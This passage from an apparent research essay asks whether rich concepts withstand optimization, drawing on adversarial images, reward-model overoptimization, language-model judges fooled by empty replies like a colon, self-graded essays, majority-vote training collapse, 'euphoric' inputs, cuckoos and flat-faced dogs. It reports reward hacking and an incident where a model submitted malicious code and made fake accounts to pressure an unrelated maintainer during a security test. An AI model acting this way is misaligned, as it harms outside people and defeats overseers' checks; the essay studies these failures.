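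Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. This may be why the separate network was very confident. It is also a problem for any safeguard that checks a plan with a second measure, like the one Gillen proposed, because even a search that never uses the second measure can exploit errors that both measures share.

The pictures show that a robust concept can withstand a limited search from a good starting point. The search began with the colours and rough layout of the right class and had to stay nearby, and the robust training covered only small changes. Because the experiment didn't search all possible pictures, it doesn't show that the highest-scoring picture for a robust classifier looks natural.

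### Constraining the search instead

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, changed the search and left the recognizer as it was. They used CLIP, an OpenAI network that turns pictures and captions into lists of 512 numbers, so that a picture and a caption that fits it get similar lists. The score is the similarity between the two lists. CLIP has a rich concept of many things, but Fort had earlier shown that small changes to the pixels could fool it. Fort and Whitaker wrote that no defence had yet worked for large models, despite hopes that size would cure this weakness. By 2025, Fort and another researcher had also made pictures that fooled GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

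When Fort and Whitaker adjusted the pixels directly to match a caption, they got the familiar meaningless patterns. Their method changes two things:

1. The search builds the picture as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusts every layer at once.
2. At each step, the search scores 32 copies of the picture, each shifted by up to 56 pixels and covered with random noise, and makes the change that helps the copies on average.

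After 100 steps, Fort and Whitaker had recognizable pictures of volcanoes in Iceland and winter nights in Cambridge, although nobody had trained CLIP to draw. With only the shifts, the noise and several versions of CLIP, the pictures had some structure but didn't hold together. Adding the layers made them look natural, but the layers weren't enough on their own either.

The recognizer was the same throughout, so the search method must be why one search produced noise and another a realistic volcano. But the layers contain no information about volcanoes, so the picture's content must have come from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker argue that many different pictures, some natural and some meaningless, match the same list of 512 numbers, and that the search method determines which kind you find.

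If this is right, CLIP gives an agent no reason to prefer the natural picture. The agent would need another reason to search this way, such as the self-distrust that Vivek Hebbar described. The layers don't rule out any picture either, since the finest layer alone could draw all of them, including the meaningless ones. But a change to a coarse layer moves thousands of pixels together, so large shapes probably form before fine noise. A longer or cleverer search might still find the meaningless pictures. The shifts and noise protect in a different way, by changing what the search maximizes, so a pattern that works only when every pixel is in place no longer scores well.

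The realistic pictures also had problems. CLIP gives a high score to a picture with the right words written on it, so a search for a volcano may produce a picture with the caption written in it. To prevent this, Fort and Whitaker also steered the search away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They used "multiple exposure" in the same way to keep several images from piling up in one picture. People removed the written labels because they saw them and didn't want them. Such labels are the kind of failure Cannell described, since a picture with writing on it can still be realistic.

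Fort and Whitaker can't fully explain why the layers help. The method also worked badly with some versions of CLIP, for no obvious reason, so the choice of recognizer must matter somewhat, even if the constraint matters more.

### Searching against neurons and people

Nobody in the 2022 discussion knew what would happen if someone searched for the picture that most strongly activated a particular person's face-recognition circuits. One participant expected it to look as strange as the networks' pictures, and suggested that cartoon faces, with their exaggerated features, might be a step in that direction. Neuroscientists had already run such searches on monkeys. Their method resembles Tinbergen's experiments with the painted gull heads, except that a computer makes the dummies and can test a great many of them.

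*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, describes a version of the experiment that uses a network as a model of the brain. Researchers show an animal natural pictures, record its neurons' responses and train a network to predict them. They then use the network to make pictures that should excite particular neurons as much as possible, and show these to the animal. The neurons' responses match the predictions.

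Bashivan and colleagues did this in 2019 with three macaques, recording from V4, an area partway along the brain's visual pathway. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, the natural-looking set had 640 grey pictures of 64 objects, including faces, animals and chairs, at random sizes and angles against unrelated backgrounds. The synthetic set consisted of pixel patterns designed to produce high activity at chosen sites. The monkeys saw each picture 31 to 51 times, and the researchers counted the spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared.

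Ponce and colleagues, also in 2019, worked without the stand-in. A generator makes a batch of pictures, the monkey looks at them, and the next batch is based on the ones that made the neuron fire most. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, which uses the same approach, explains that this generator can produce an enormous range of contours, colours and textures that need not look like any object. The pictures that appear to excite the neuron most therefore depend partly on what the generator can produce.

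The later paper *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* compared two searches guided by the same neuron at the same time. One used BigGAN, which draws whole objects, and the other used a generator better suited to textures. The researchers mixed the two sets of pictures at random and showed each picture for a tenth of a second, so that changes in the monkey's attention would affect both searches equally. The same neuron can end up with a picture of an object from one search and a texture from the other. Fort and Whitaker's experiment likewise kept the recognizer fixed while changing the range of the search.

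These experiments show that search can find images that strongly activate living neurons, but they are weak evidence about whether an animal's concepts resist such search. A neuron in V4 is a small part of the machinery for recognizing a face, so a stronger response to a texture than to any face is not an error. The monkeys only looked at a screen, and nobody tested whether one would prefer the picture that activated the neuron most to a companion.

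Similar work on people has moved a little closer to studying feeling. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, researchers used BigGAN to make 100 pictures in each of 1,000 classes, found which classes a model of the brain responded to best, and refined pictures within those classes. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes a search for pictures that would most excite the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. The search used a model of the amygdala, so its best pictures may exploit errors in the model that a real amygdala doesn't share.

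For a whole concept, the best evidence comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). Gaziv and colleagues searched for small changes to a picture, using robust artificial neural network (ANN) classifiers as a stand-in for the human viewer. The changes they found strongly disrupted people's judgements of what was in the picture, and could also push those judgements toward a category the researchers had chosen beforehand. Scientists had generally believed that small changes of the kind that fool networks don't affect what people see.

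Human visual concepts are about as rich as any, yet a search still found nearby pictures that people misclassified. Human vision must have seemed stable partly because searches used a poor model of it. An agent that searches against its own concept doesn't need a model, since it can consult the concept directly. These pictures were fooling inputs and not superstimuli in the strict sense, because people put them in the wrong category but nobody showed that they responded to them more strongly than to the real thing. A viewer who learned how a picture had been made would probably take back their answer.

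The result also makes the pictures from robust classifiers a little less reassuring. People judge these pictures to be natural, but the experiment suggests that people and robust classifiers share some weaknesses. Pictures optimized against one can mislead the other, so human approval is not an entirely independent check.

### From pictures to care

For most purposes, a picture that looks like a face to everyone is a picture of a face. In a recorded conversation with Erdil about Grace's argument, Ronny Fernandez, who found it more convincing than Erdil did, suggested that the analogy failed here. People can judge a drawing of a face almost perfectly by looking at it. They can't judge plans this way, or even whether a diamond is still in a locked room, since it might look safe on every camera after a thief has taken it. Erdil agreed. Developers can train a face network until its mistakes are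 rare because they recognize a mistake when they see one, but they often couldn't recognize the mistakes of an AI that looks after people.

Erdil added that mistakes with faces do little harm. He guessed that one or two in a million pictures from Grace's generator would look very wrong, and the developers could correct the network when they found one. But if an AI were in charge of something important, the first such mistake might leave no chance to correct it. He thought it was clear that no one would trust the generator's learned concept of a face enough to connect it to an arbitrarily powerful optimizer.

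An older argument about faces shows that even a perfect recognizer would miss something. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and that value what they recognize as happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent version would fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered in 2006 that anyone able to build such a machine could also build a recognizer better than any human, and that a tiny smiley face would certainly not fool it.

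The work on robust classifiers gives Hibbard some support, since it shows that training can rule out many of the crudest fakes. But even a flawless recognizer would give high scores to people whose brains the machine had altered to make them happy. Cannell thought people engineered for docility and bliss were a more realistic outcome than smiley faces.

The image experiments also provide no evidence about endorsed replacements, because nobody minds when a search changes one picture of a dog into another.

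## Experiments with language models as judges and as their own judges

Language models have much richer concepts than image classifiers, so if richness protects a concept from search, that protection should appear in language models. They are convenient to test because developers already use them as judges, training one model to write answers that a second scores highly.

In that arrangement, the judge only reacts, and the training process does the optimizing from outside. In a smaller group of experiments, a single model both produces the options and judges them, which is closer to the caretaker's situation.

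### The rise and fall of true quality

Developers had often seen answers get worse when they trained a model too hard for high scores from a learned judge, but measuring the effect would have required people to grade a huge number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. They then searched for answers that a small judge scored highly and checked how the large judge scored them.

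True quality rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, the average gain followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the model's ordinary answers and the selected ones, and α and β depend on the judge. The KL divergence for the best of n answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly, from about 2.4 for the best of 1,000 answers to 3.2 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the result of searching 60,000.

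The gain peaks when d is α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gain would peak when the search compares about 1,400 answers. Comparing 60,000 would lose only about 7% of the peak gain, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion. This decline is much gentler than in the earlier example of rare fooling inputs, where quality collapsed soon after the peak.

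Larger judges did better. If a better judge halved β in this example, the peak gain would double, and the best number of answers to search would grow from 1,400 to about 200 billion. But α and β changed roughly with the logarithm of the judge's size, so each further improvement of the same amount requires multiplying the size by about the same factor. The curve also eventually turns down for any β above zero.

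By contrast, when Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter answering model with a 6-billion-parameter one, true quality peaked at almost the same d, so the larger model did not exploit the judge any sooner. The amount of search mattered more than the answering model's ability. The usual penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour had about the same effect as stopping early, so it didn't help.

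Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, so the judges' errors must have been of some other kind, such as heavy-tailed. The experiment may understate the problem, because the judge whose scores the researchers treated as the truth was a language model of the same design as the others. If a search had found an answer that exploited a weakness all the judges shared, that answer would have counted as an improvement.

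Later work has found the same pattern without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a model directly on people's preferences. With GPT-4's choices as a proxy for true quality, the results fit the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, whose formula has log d in place of d inside the brackets. Long answers often score well without being better, but discouraging them did not stop the fall in quality and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) observes that earlier researchers often took the judge as given, without asking how much search the judge's training data could support.

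### Judges that accept a colon as an answer

Gao's judges were small models built only to produce a score. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied capable general-purpose models as judges in a task that should have been easy. The judge reads a question, the correct answer and a response, and decides whether the response is correct.

Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and was producing only short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, an open model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these correct.

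They then tested a range of judges with ten empty responses, using five sets of questions. The responses included a colon, a blank space and the word for "solution" in three other languages. A judge should reject all of them. The table shows how often each judge accepted one, and how well it agreed with people on ordinary answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

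| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst response and question set | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
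| Repaired judge, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Repaired judge, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Qwen2.5-72B agrees with people better than the 7-billion-parameter version does, yet it accepted about five times as many empty responses. Across the Qwen2.5 family, the rate of false acceptances went up and down as size increased. The smallest model was the hardest to fool, but it agreed with people barely more than chance would. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models combined good agreement with few false acceptances, and the largest models were easy to fool again. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may be out of date, but they are clear evidence that a judge can get better at grading ordinary answers while getting worse at grading the answers a search finds.

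A low rate in one subject also did not guarantee a low rate in another. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted under 1% of empty responses on a broad set of questions but 28% on competition mathematics. Its worst result came from a blank space given as the answer to a high-school mathematics problem.

A model with 72 billion parameters presumably has the concept of an answer and would not call a colon one if asked. Yet as a judge of grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted non-answers such as a colon 87.6% of the time. The rate fell to zero when Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the correct answer. Perhaps a strong judge that sees the question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the correct answer, and says yes with little attention to the response. Whatever the reason, a small change in how the judge used its concept of an answer had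 a large effect. More reasoning did not reliably help. When the 7-billion-parameter model was asked to reason first and the majority of five verdicts was taken, its acceptance rate on the same problems rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

To repair the judges, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences as wrong answers. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained two new judges on the mixture. None of the added sentences matched any of the ten test responses, so the judges had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. Most of the gain came from the ordinary examples, though, since an existing judge trained on those alone accepted only 1.1% of empty responses.

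As with the robust classifiers, training on failures made the concept harder to exploit while reducing normal accuracy only slightly. But the near-zero rates are for ten fixed responses, and a model in training would keep trying others. Zhao and colleagues mention the end of an answer as one place to look for these, since a model may only appear to reflect on its work or check it there.

### One model as writer and grader

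A model that grades its own work has, in some sense, all the information its judge has. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, and later GPT-4, as both writer and judge in an essay-editing task. They started with 23 college application essays by human students. The model graded an essay against a rubric, suggested improvements, and rewrote the essay using those suggestions, repeating this for five rounds. Three experienced human readers graded each essay against the same rubric, and no reader saw two versions of the same essay.

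GPT-3.5's scores for the original essays roughly matched the human readers' scores, but it scored its own revisions much higher than they did. By the last round the readers thought the essays were getting worse, while the model's scores held steady. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but the readers' scores for them rose in the later rounds, so the more capable model was less susceptible to the problem in this experiment.

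Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay separately, without the conversation that had produced it, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. This suggests that the judge's scoring became more lenient over the conversation it shared with the writer, and that the essays did not exploit a general flaw in the model's concept of a good essay. Five rewrites is a very weak search, so it would be worrying if that were enough to find such a flaw.

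With GPT-3.5, the gap was larger when the writer and judge were both given three earlier rounds than when both were given one. When they were given different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one of them had more. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same ways.

This suggests a low-effort safeguard for an agent that designs things. Before the caretaker acts on its favourite design, it could show the design to a copy of itself that took no part in the search. The copy would catch a judgement that had drifted during the search, but not a flaw in the caretaker's original concept, since the copy would share it.

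### Training on a model's own votes

Reinforcement learning allows a much longer search than five rewrites. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without using any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and training rewarded every solution whose final answer matched the most common answer among the 32.

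This worked well at first. At its peak, the model's accuracy on new problems was about double what it had been before training. On the hardest training set, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the model's reward suddenly jumped. The model was now writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which ensured that its answers agreed with each other.

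*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a stranger version of this in a 3-billion-parameter model. When asked for a sugar solution of a certain strength, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Since all its attempts gave the same answer, each received the full reward.

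The model could evidently still work out the right answer, but training did not use that ability. Training searched for agreement, as measured by a vote, and achieved it, but agreement is a good sign of correctness only as long as wrong answers tend to differ from one another. The model was never asked whether 0 grams was a sensible amount of sugar, so these results are weak evidence about whether a rich concept can withstand a search. They are better evidence that a search can bypass a rich concept without having to fool it.

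*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, rewarding the majority answer drives a model to give its most likely answer every time, whether or not that answer is right. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model was trained this way on competition problems. Its answers to the same problem became consistent much faster than those of a model trained on the correct answers, but they were no more accurate.

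Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or prevent the collapse:

- They could stop at the right moment by checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers. One percent of the training problems was enough.
- They could train on only the easiest third of the problems, where the model kept improving through three passes.
- They could collect the votes once, from the original model, and keep those answers fixed throughout training.

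The fixed votes performed about as well as the changing ones and made training much more stable. More generally, if a searching agent's concept shifts toward whatever the agent has been producing, the agent can reach a perfect score without finding an option that would have scored highly under the original concept. For example, a caretaker that updated its idea of a child from the robots in its workshop would have this problem.

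The collapse isn't inevitable, and researchers still disagree about when to expect it. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes newer safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) calls the question of when such training works unsettled and tries to explain when votes can replace a real check. Shafayat and colleagues tested only one model, so their results don't show whether a larger one would have taken longer to collapse.

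### Inputs optimized for a model's own preferences

Essays and mathematics problems can be judged by standards outside the model. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues instead searched for the inputs a model itself would most prefer. They showed a model pairs of inputs, asked which it preferred, and optimized new inputs to win these comparisons. They call the optimized inputs "euphorics".

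For images, the researchers used the kind of gradient search that finds the pictures a classifier scores highest. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, describes the process for Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a model that reads both images and text. The search began with random noise and ran for 500 steps. The image's score passed that of the best natural picture at about step 75 and levelled off well above it. The finished images still look like noise to a person, but the models described them as showing kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces and, in one case, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby.

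These images are the closest thing so far to Tinbergen's striped rod for a language model. When the researchers mixed 30 images with 644 written descriptions, the model ranked the optimized images above at least 97% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured". In another test, the model chose among four unlabelled options, one of which always led to an optimized image. Over 100 rounds, the 72-billion-parameter model chose that option 82% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same series chose it 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

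The larger model therefore showed no more resistance. It may not have been more strongly attracted either, since a more capable model should also learn faster what each option leads to. A newer 32-billion-parameter model scored 78%, which fits that explanation.

If the model mistook the noise for a laughing baby, the image was a fooling input, and the model might no longer prefer it after learning what it was. The guide reports that an image optimized for one model has little or no effect on another. So these images seem to exploit peculiarities of a particular network, and a second model might easily expose them. The model still performed about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so the images don't simply confuse it. They also affected more than the choices they were optimized for. Ren told Fortune (2026) that they made the model report higher wellbeing and made it less likely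 to end a conversation.

Models' responses to the optimized texts are harder to dismiss as misperceptions. One text begins "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves, gentle breeze, sound of children's laughter nearby" and goes on to mention fresh bread, tea and good friends, with nothing hidden from the model. In what the Center for AI Safety calls contrived settings, models chose such a text over saving a human life.

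This looks like an endorsed replacement, but the comparison is odd because a sentence about a cure for cancer doesn't cure anyone. A model that prefers a pleasant paragraph to that sentence might still work on the cure if it had the chance. To test care, the researchers would have needed a model that already looked after somebody and could give that person up in exchange for the text. The ML Safety Newsletter's *AI Wellbeing* warns that blindly maximizing AI preferences probably wouldn't produce outcomes people want. The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from models' stated preferences in hypothetical choices.

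It is also unclear whether a stable preference amounts to anything like a feeling. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes checking whether several measures of a state agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The optimized images do fairly well on the first test, and the choices over 100 rounds count somewhat toward the second. Even a model that fully passed both would only have shown that it liked something, not that it cared about it. A parent who enjoys a child's company is usually also concerned for the child, but the search in this study could only have found what maximizes the enjoyment.

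A search can also produce winners that look ordinary. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) tested nine leading models on choosing between two images when shopping, hiring, house-hunting or picking a hotel. Edits by an image generator changed the models' decisions significantly, and repeated rounds of editing and comparison biased them further. The models were deciding on somebody's behalf, which is closer to care than stating a preference is. But they only reacted to images that the researchers had edited.

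### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

The judge that accepted a colon and the model that answered 0 both failed to use knowledge they had. The same failure occurred in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but there another person's interests were at stake.

In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet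 connection was real. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would do real harm.

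The finding matters because it shows that a model can have a concept without acting on it, although no one was searching for a superstimulus here and the model wasn't drawn to a substitute for the maintainer. Mythos 5 could recognize a real person and say why the attack would be wrong, so a developer who tested its concepts by asking questions would have found no problem. But it often didn't use those concepts while working on the task. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 did consider the maintainer, it often reasoned badly. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such files.

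The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. A model might also suspect a simulation while working but take the same evidence at face value when answering a question, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often. Opus 5.5, the one model that did not attack, may have held back partly because it more often suspected an alignment test.

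## When someone else does the searching: cuckoos, breeders and markets

Researchers set up these tests on language models and could stop them at any time, but other searches run with nobody in charge. Natural selection has produced birds that rely on other birds to raise their young, and breeders and food companies have spent decades finding out what people will buy. The host birds and the customers mostly react to what they meet, so their experience is a good test of whether an agent that reacts to a care target without optimizing for it is safe.

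### A chick that sounds like a brood

A female common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a much smaller bird, often a reed warbler. The cuckoo chick usually hatches first. A few hours later, still naked and blind, it pushes the warblers' eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The warblers then feed it for about five weeks, as it grows to six times their weight.

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) reviews experiments by Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble on why the warblers work so hard to feed a cuckoo chick. The chick's size alone doesn't explain it, because warblers given a single blackbird or song thrush chick of the same weight brought it less food than they would have brought a cuckoo.

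The difference was the begging call. A single reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a whole brood about 3.6 times, while a lone cuckoo calls 5.6 times. When the researchers played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush, the warblers fed it as much as they would a cuckoo. A recording of a warbler brood had the same effect.

Kilner told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, that the team found cuckoo chicks use the rules that already exist between parents and chicks rather than some special trick. Warblers decide how much food to bring based on the open mouths they see and the calls they hear. A lone cuckoo chick has only one mouth to show, so it compensates by calling more. The chick of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo also grows up alone, but it displays bare patches of skin on its wings that look like extra mouths.

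Whether the cuckoo chick is a superstimulus depends on what it is compared with. It gets far more food than a single warbler chick would, but only about as much as an average brood, and warblers will work harder than that if someone adds chicks to their nest. Its bright red mouth, long a favourite example of a superstimulus, may not bring it extra food. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, reddened the mouths of young robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, and the parents did not feed them more.

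Davies suggests that a cuckoo might gain little by begging harder, because it would then depend on a rate of feeding that its hosts had not evolved to keep up. Natural selection favours cuckoos that survive to breed, and the hosts' response matters only insofar as it helps them do so. Selection, the outside optimizer here, therefore stopped well short of the maximal satisfier, although the warblers had already lost all their chicks.

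The call also seems to work better on some hosts than others. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played cuckoo calls at the nests of barn swallows in northeastern China, where cuckoos seldom use swallows as hosts. Males brought less food than when they heard swallow chicks or a silent loudspeaker, and females also brought less when the calls came from cuckoos raised by a common host. The researchers had expected the swallows to bring more. The comparison is imperfect because the silent session always came first and the cuckoo recordings were slightly quieter than the swallow ones. But it doesn't support the idea that the call works on any parent bird, just as an image optimized for one language model had little effect on another.

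### What it costs to check

Reed warblers defend themselves by attacking cuckoos near the nest and throwing out eggs that look wrong. Cuckoos can't use songbirds that nest in holes or feed their young on seeds, and these birds hardly ever reject a strange egg, so egg rejection probably evolved in response to cuckoos.

Checking has a price, which Davies and his colleagues worked out for cuckoo eggs that closely match the warblers' own:

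1. Warblers that accept every egg keep four of their own if no cuckoo has visited and none if one has.
2. Warblers that reject suspicious eggs pick the wrong one 30% of the time, and they sometimes crack their own eggs while removing the cuckoo's. If a cuckoo has visited, they save 1.75 eggs on average.
3. If no cuckoo has visited, the same mistakes leave them with 3.6 eggs instead of four.
4. Rejecting is therefore worthwhile only if cuckoos visit more than about 19% of nests.

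The warblers' behaviour roughly follows this arithmetic. They rejected 3% of well-matched model eggs, but 56% when the researchers also put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. At Wicken Fen, near Cambridge, cuckoos visited 22% of nests in 1985 and only 2% to 6% a decade later. Over the same period, the warblers went from rejecting badly matched eggs at 75% of nests to rejecting them at 25%, which Davies considers too fast for genetic change. An agent that distrusts its own concept has to know roughly how often the concept fails, and the warblers seem to estimate this by watching for cuckoos.

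A warbler that throws out a slightly odd egg will still feed any chick it finds in its nest. Davies favours an explanation based on learning. If warblers learned what their chicks look like from their first brood, a pair whose first brood was a cuckoo would reject their own young from then on, so it is safer to accept every chick. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, doubts this, partly because birds of many host species can recognize a foreign egg in their first breeding season. Grim points out that hosts that are good at rejecting eggs seldom meet a cuckoo chick, so they face little pressure to evolve a defence against one.

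Some hosts do have such a defence. Grim describes two studies in which gerygones, small Australian songbirds, picked up live cuckoo chicks in their beaks and threw them out of the nest. In one study they did this soon after the cuckoo hatched and never removed their own young by mistake, although the sample was small, but in the other they made mistakes.

Cuckoos have also evolved in response to their hosts. Langmore, Grealy and colleagues (2024), in *What's that in my nest?*, explain that when hosts reject odd-looking chicks, only the cuckoo chicks that look most like the hosts' own survive. As a result, the chicks of each bronze-cuckoo species look almost identical to those of its host. In northern Queensland, one species has split into two subspecies that live in the same area, and the chicks of each look like those of a different gerygone species.

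The gerygones are better evidence about rich concepts than reed warblers, whose rule for chicks is very crude. The gerygones' more accurate concept protects them from the fakes that fool a reed warbler. But the cuckoos that survived to breed were the ones that got past that concept, so the fakes became harder for gerygones to detect.

### Dogs bred to look like babies

People know far more about dogs than a gerygone knows about its chicks, and most dog owners would hate to see their dog struggle to breathe. Yet pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs, many of which have trouble breathing, have become very popular.

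Flat-faced dogs have a large round head, big eyes and a small nose. These features, known as the "baby schema", make adults want to look after whatever has them. *Selection for Short-Nose and Small Size Creates a Behavioural Trade-Off in Dogs* (2025) calls this the most widely accepted explanation for the dogs' popularity, but also lists fashion, status and self-expression as possible reasons.

A short skull leaves too little room for the soft tissue inside it, which can block the airway. Vets call this brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS) and grade it by listening to the dog before and after three minutes of exercise. *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS* (Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results in which only 7% of pugs, 10% of French bulldogs and 10.9% of bulldogs showed no sign of it. Not all the others were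 ill, since the mildest grade covers noises audible only through a stethoscope. In *Characterisation of Brachycephalic Obstructive Airway Syndrome in French Bulldogs* (2015), 43% of the 70 dogs that had not come in as patients were clinically affected.

Tomlinson and colleagues examined 898 dogs of 14 other short-skulled breeds, and only the Maltese and the Pomeranian had no clinically significant breathing problems. Flatter faces, narrower nostrils and excess weight were all associated with a higher risk, but together they explained only 20% of the variation. King Charles spaniels, for instance, breathed better than expected for dogs with such flat faces.

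### What owners know, and what they do about it

Some owners don't notice the problem. Of 30 owners in the French bulldog study whose dogs were clinically affected, 18 said their dog never or rarely breathed noisily or with difficulty during exercise. These owners have made a factual mistake and might choose differently if a vet explained what they were hearing.

For *Italians Can Resist Everything, Except Flat-Faced Dogs!*, Cannas, Palestrini and colleagues (2025) surveyed 320 owners of pugs and bulldogs, including French bulldogs, and 77.5% said they knew about the breathing disorders before they bought the dog. Asked what had influenced their choice, 94% mentioned the breed's behaviour and 74% its looks. About 95% liked the flat face, and 65% liked an appearance that made them feel protective.

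Knowledge may still make a difference, because these figures cover only people who had a flat-faced dog. They leave out anyone who learned about the breathing problems and chose a spaniel instead. But the survey shows that many people can know about the harm and still get a flat-faced dog. They are closer to accepting an endorsed replacement than to being fooled, although the comparison is imperfect because a pug is still a dog.

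Health seems to matter less to these buyers from the start. In *You could get the best of both breeds*, a 2026 survey of the British public, most groups of owners ranked good health among their top three reasons for choosing a dog, but owners of purebred flat-faced dogs did not. *Acquiring a Pet Dog*, a 2019 review, cites evidence that 12% of people who bought flat-faced dogs saw neither of the puppy's parents, compared with 5% of other buyers. Buyers of flat-faced dogs were also less likely to ask for health records, which gives breeders less reason to test their dogs.

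Experience of a dog's illness has more effect. Packer, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Come for the looks, stay for the personality?*, surveyed 2,168 owners of the same three breeds, and 93% said they would have the breed again. Each additional breathing-related problem in the dog was associated with 46% lower odds of saying so. For an owner who would otherwise have a 93% chance of wanting the breed again, one more problem would mean a chance of about 88%, and three more would mean about 68%.

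Owners who felt emotionally closer to their dog were much more likely to want another of the same breed, so an owner's attachment to one pug can add to the demand for traits that harm later pugs.

### A trait that went further than the public likes

If flat faces appeal to people as a superstimulus, an even flatter face should appeal more. In *Beauty versus the beast*, Youens, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this with 4,899 people in Britain. Respondents scored AI-generated pictures of each breed from 1 to 10. Each breed appeared in three versions: the usual one, one with a longer muzzle and fewer wrinkles, and one with a still flatter face.

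| French bulldog | Less extreme | Usual | Flatter still |
|---|---|---|---|
| How attractive it looks | 5.28 | 3.16 | 2.14 |
| How happy it makes the viewer | 6.29 | 3.55 | 2.17 |
| How much the viewer would like to own it | 3.38 | 2.11 | 1.61 |

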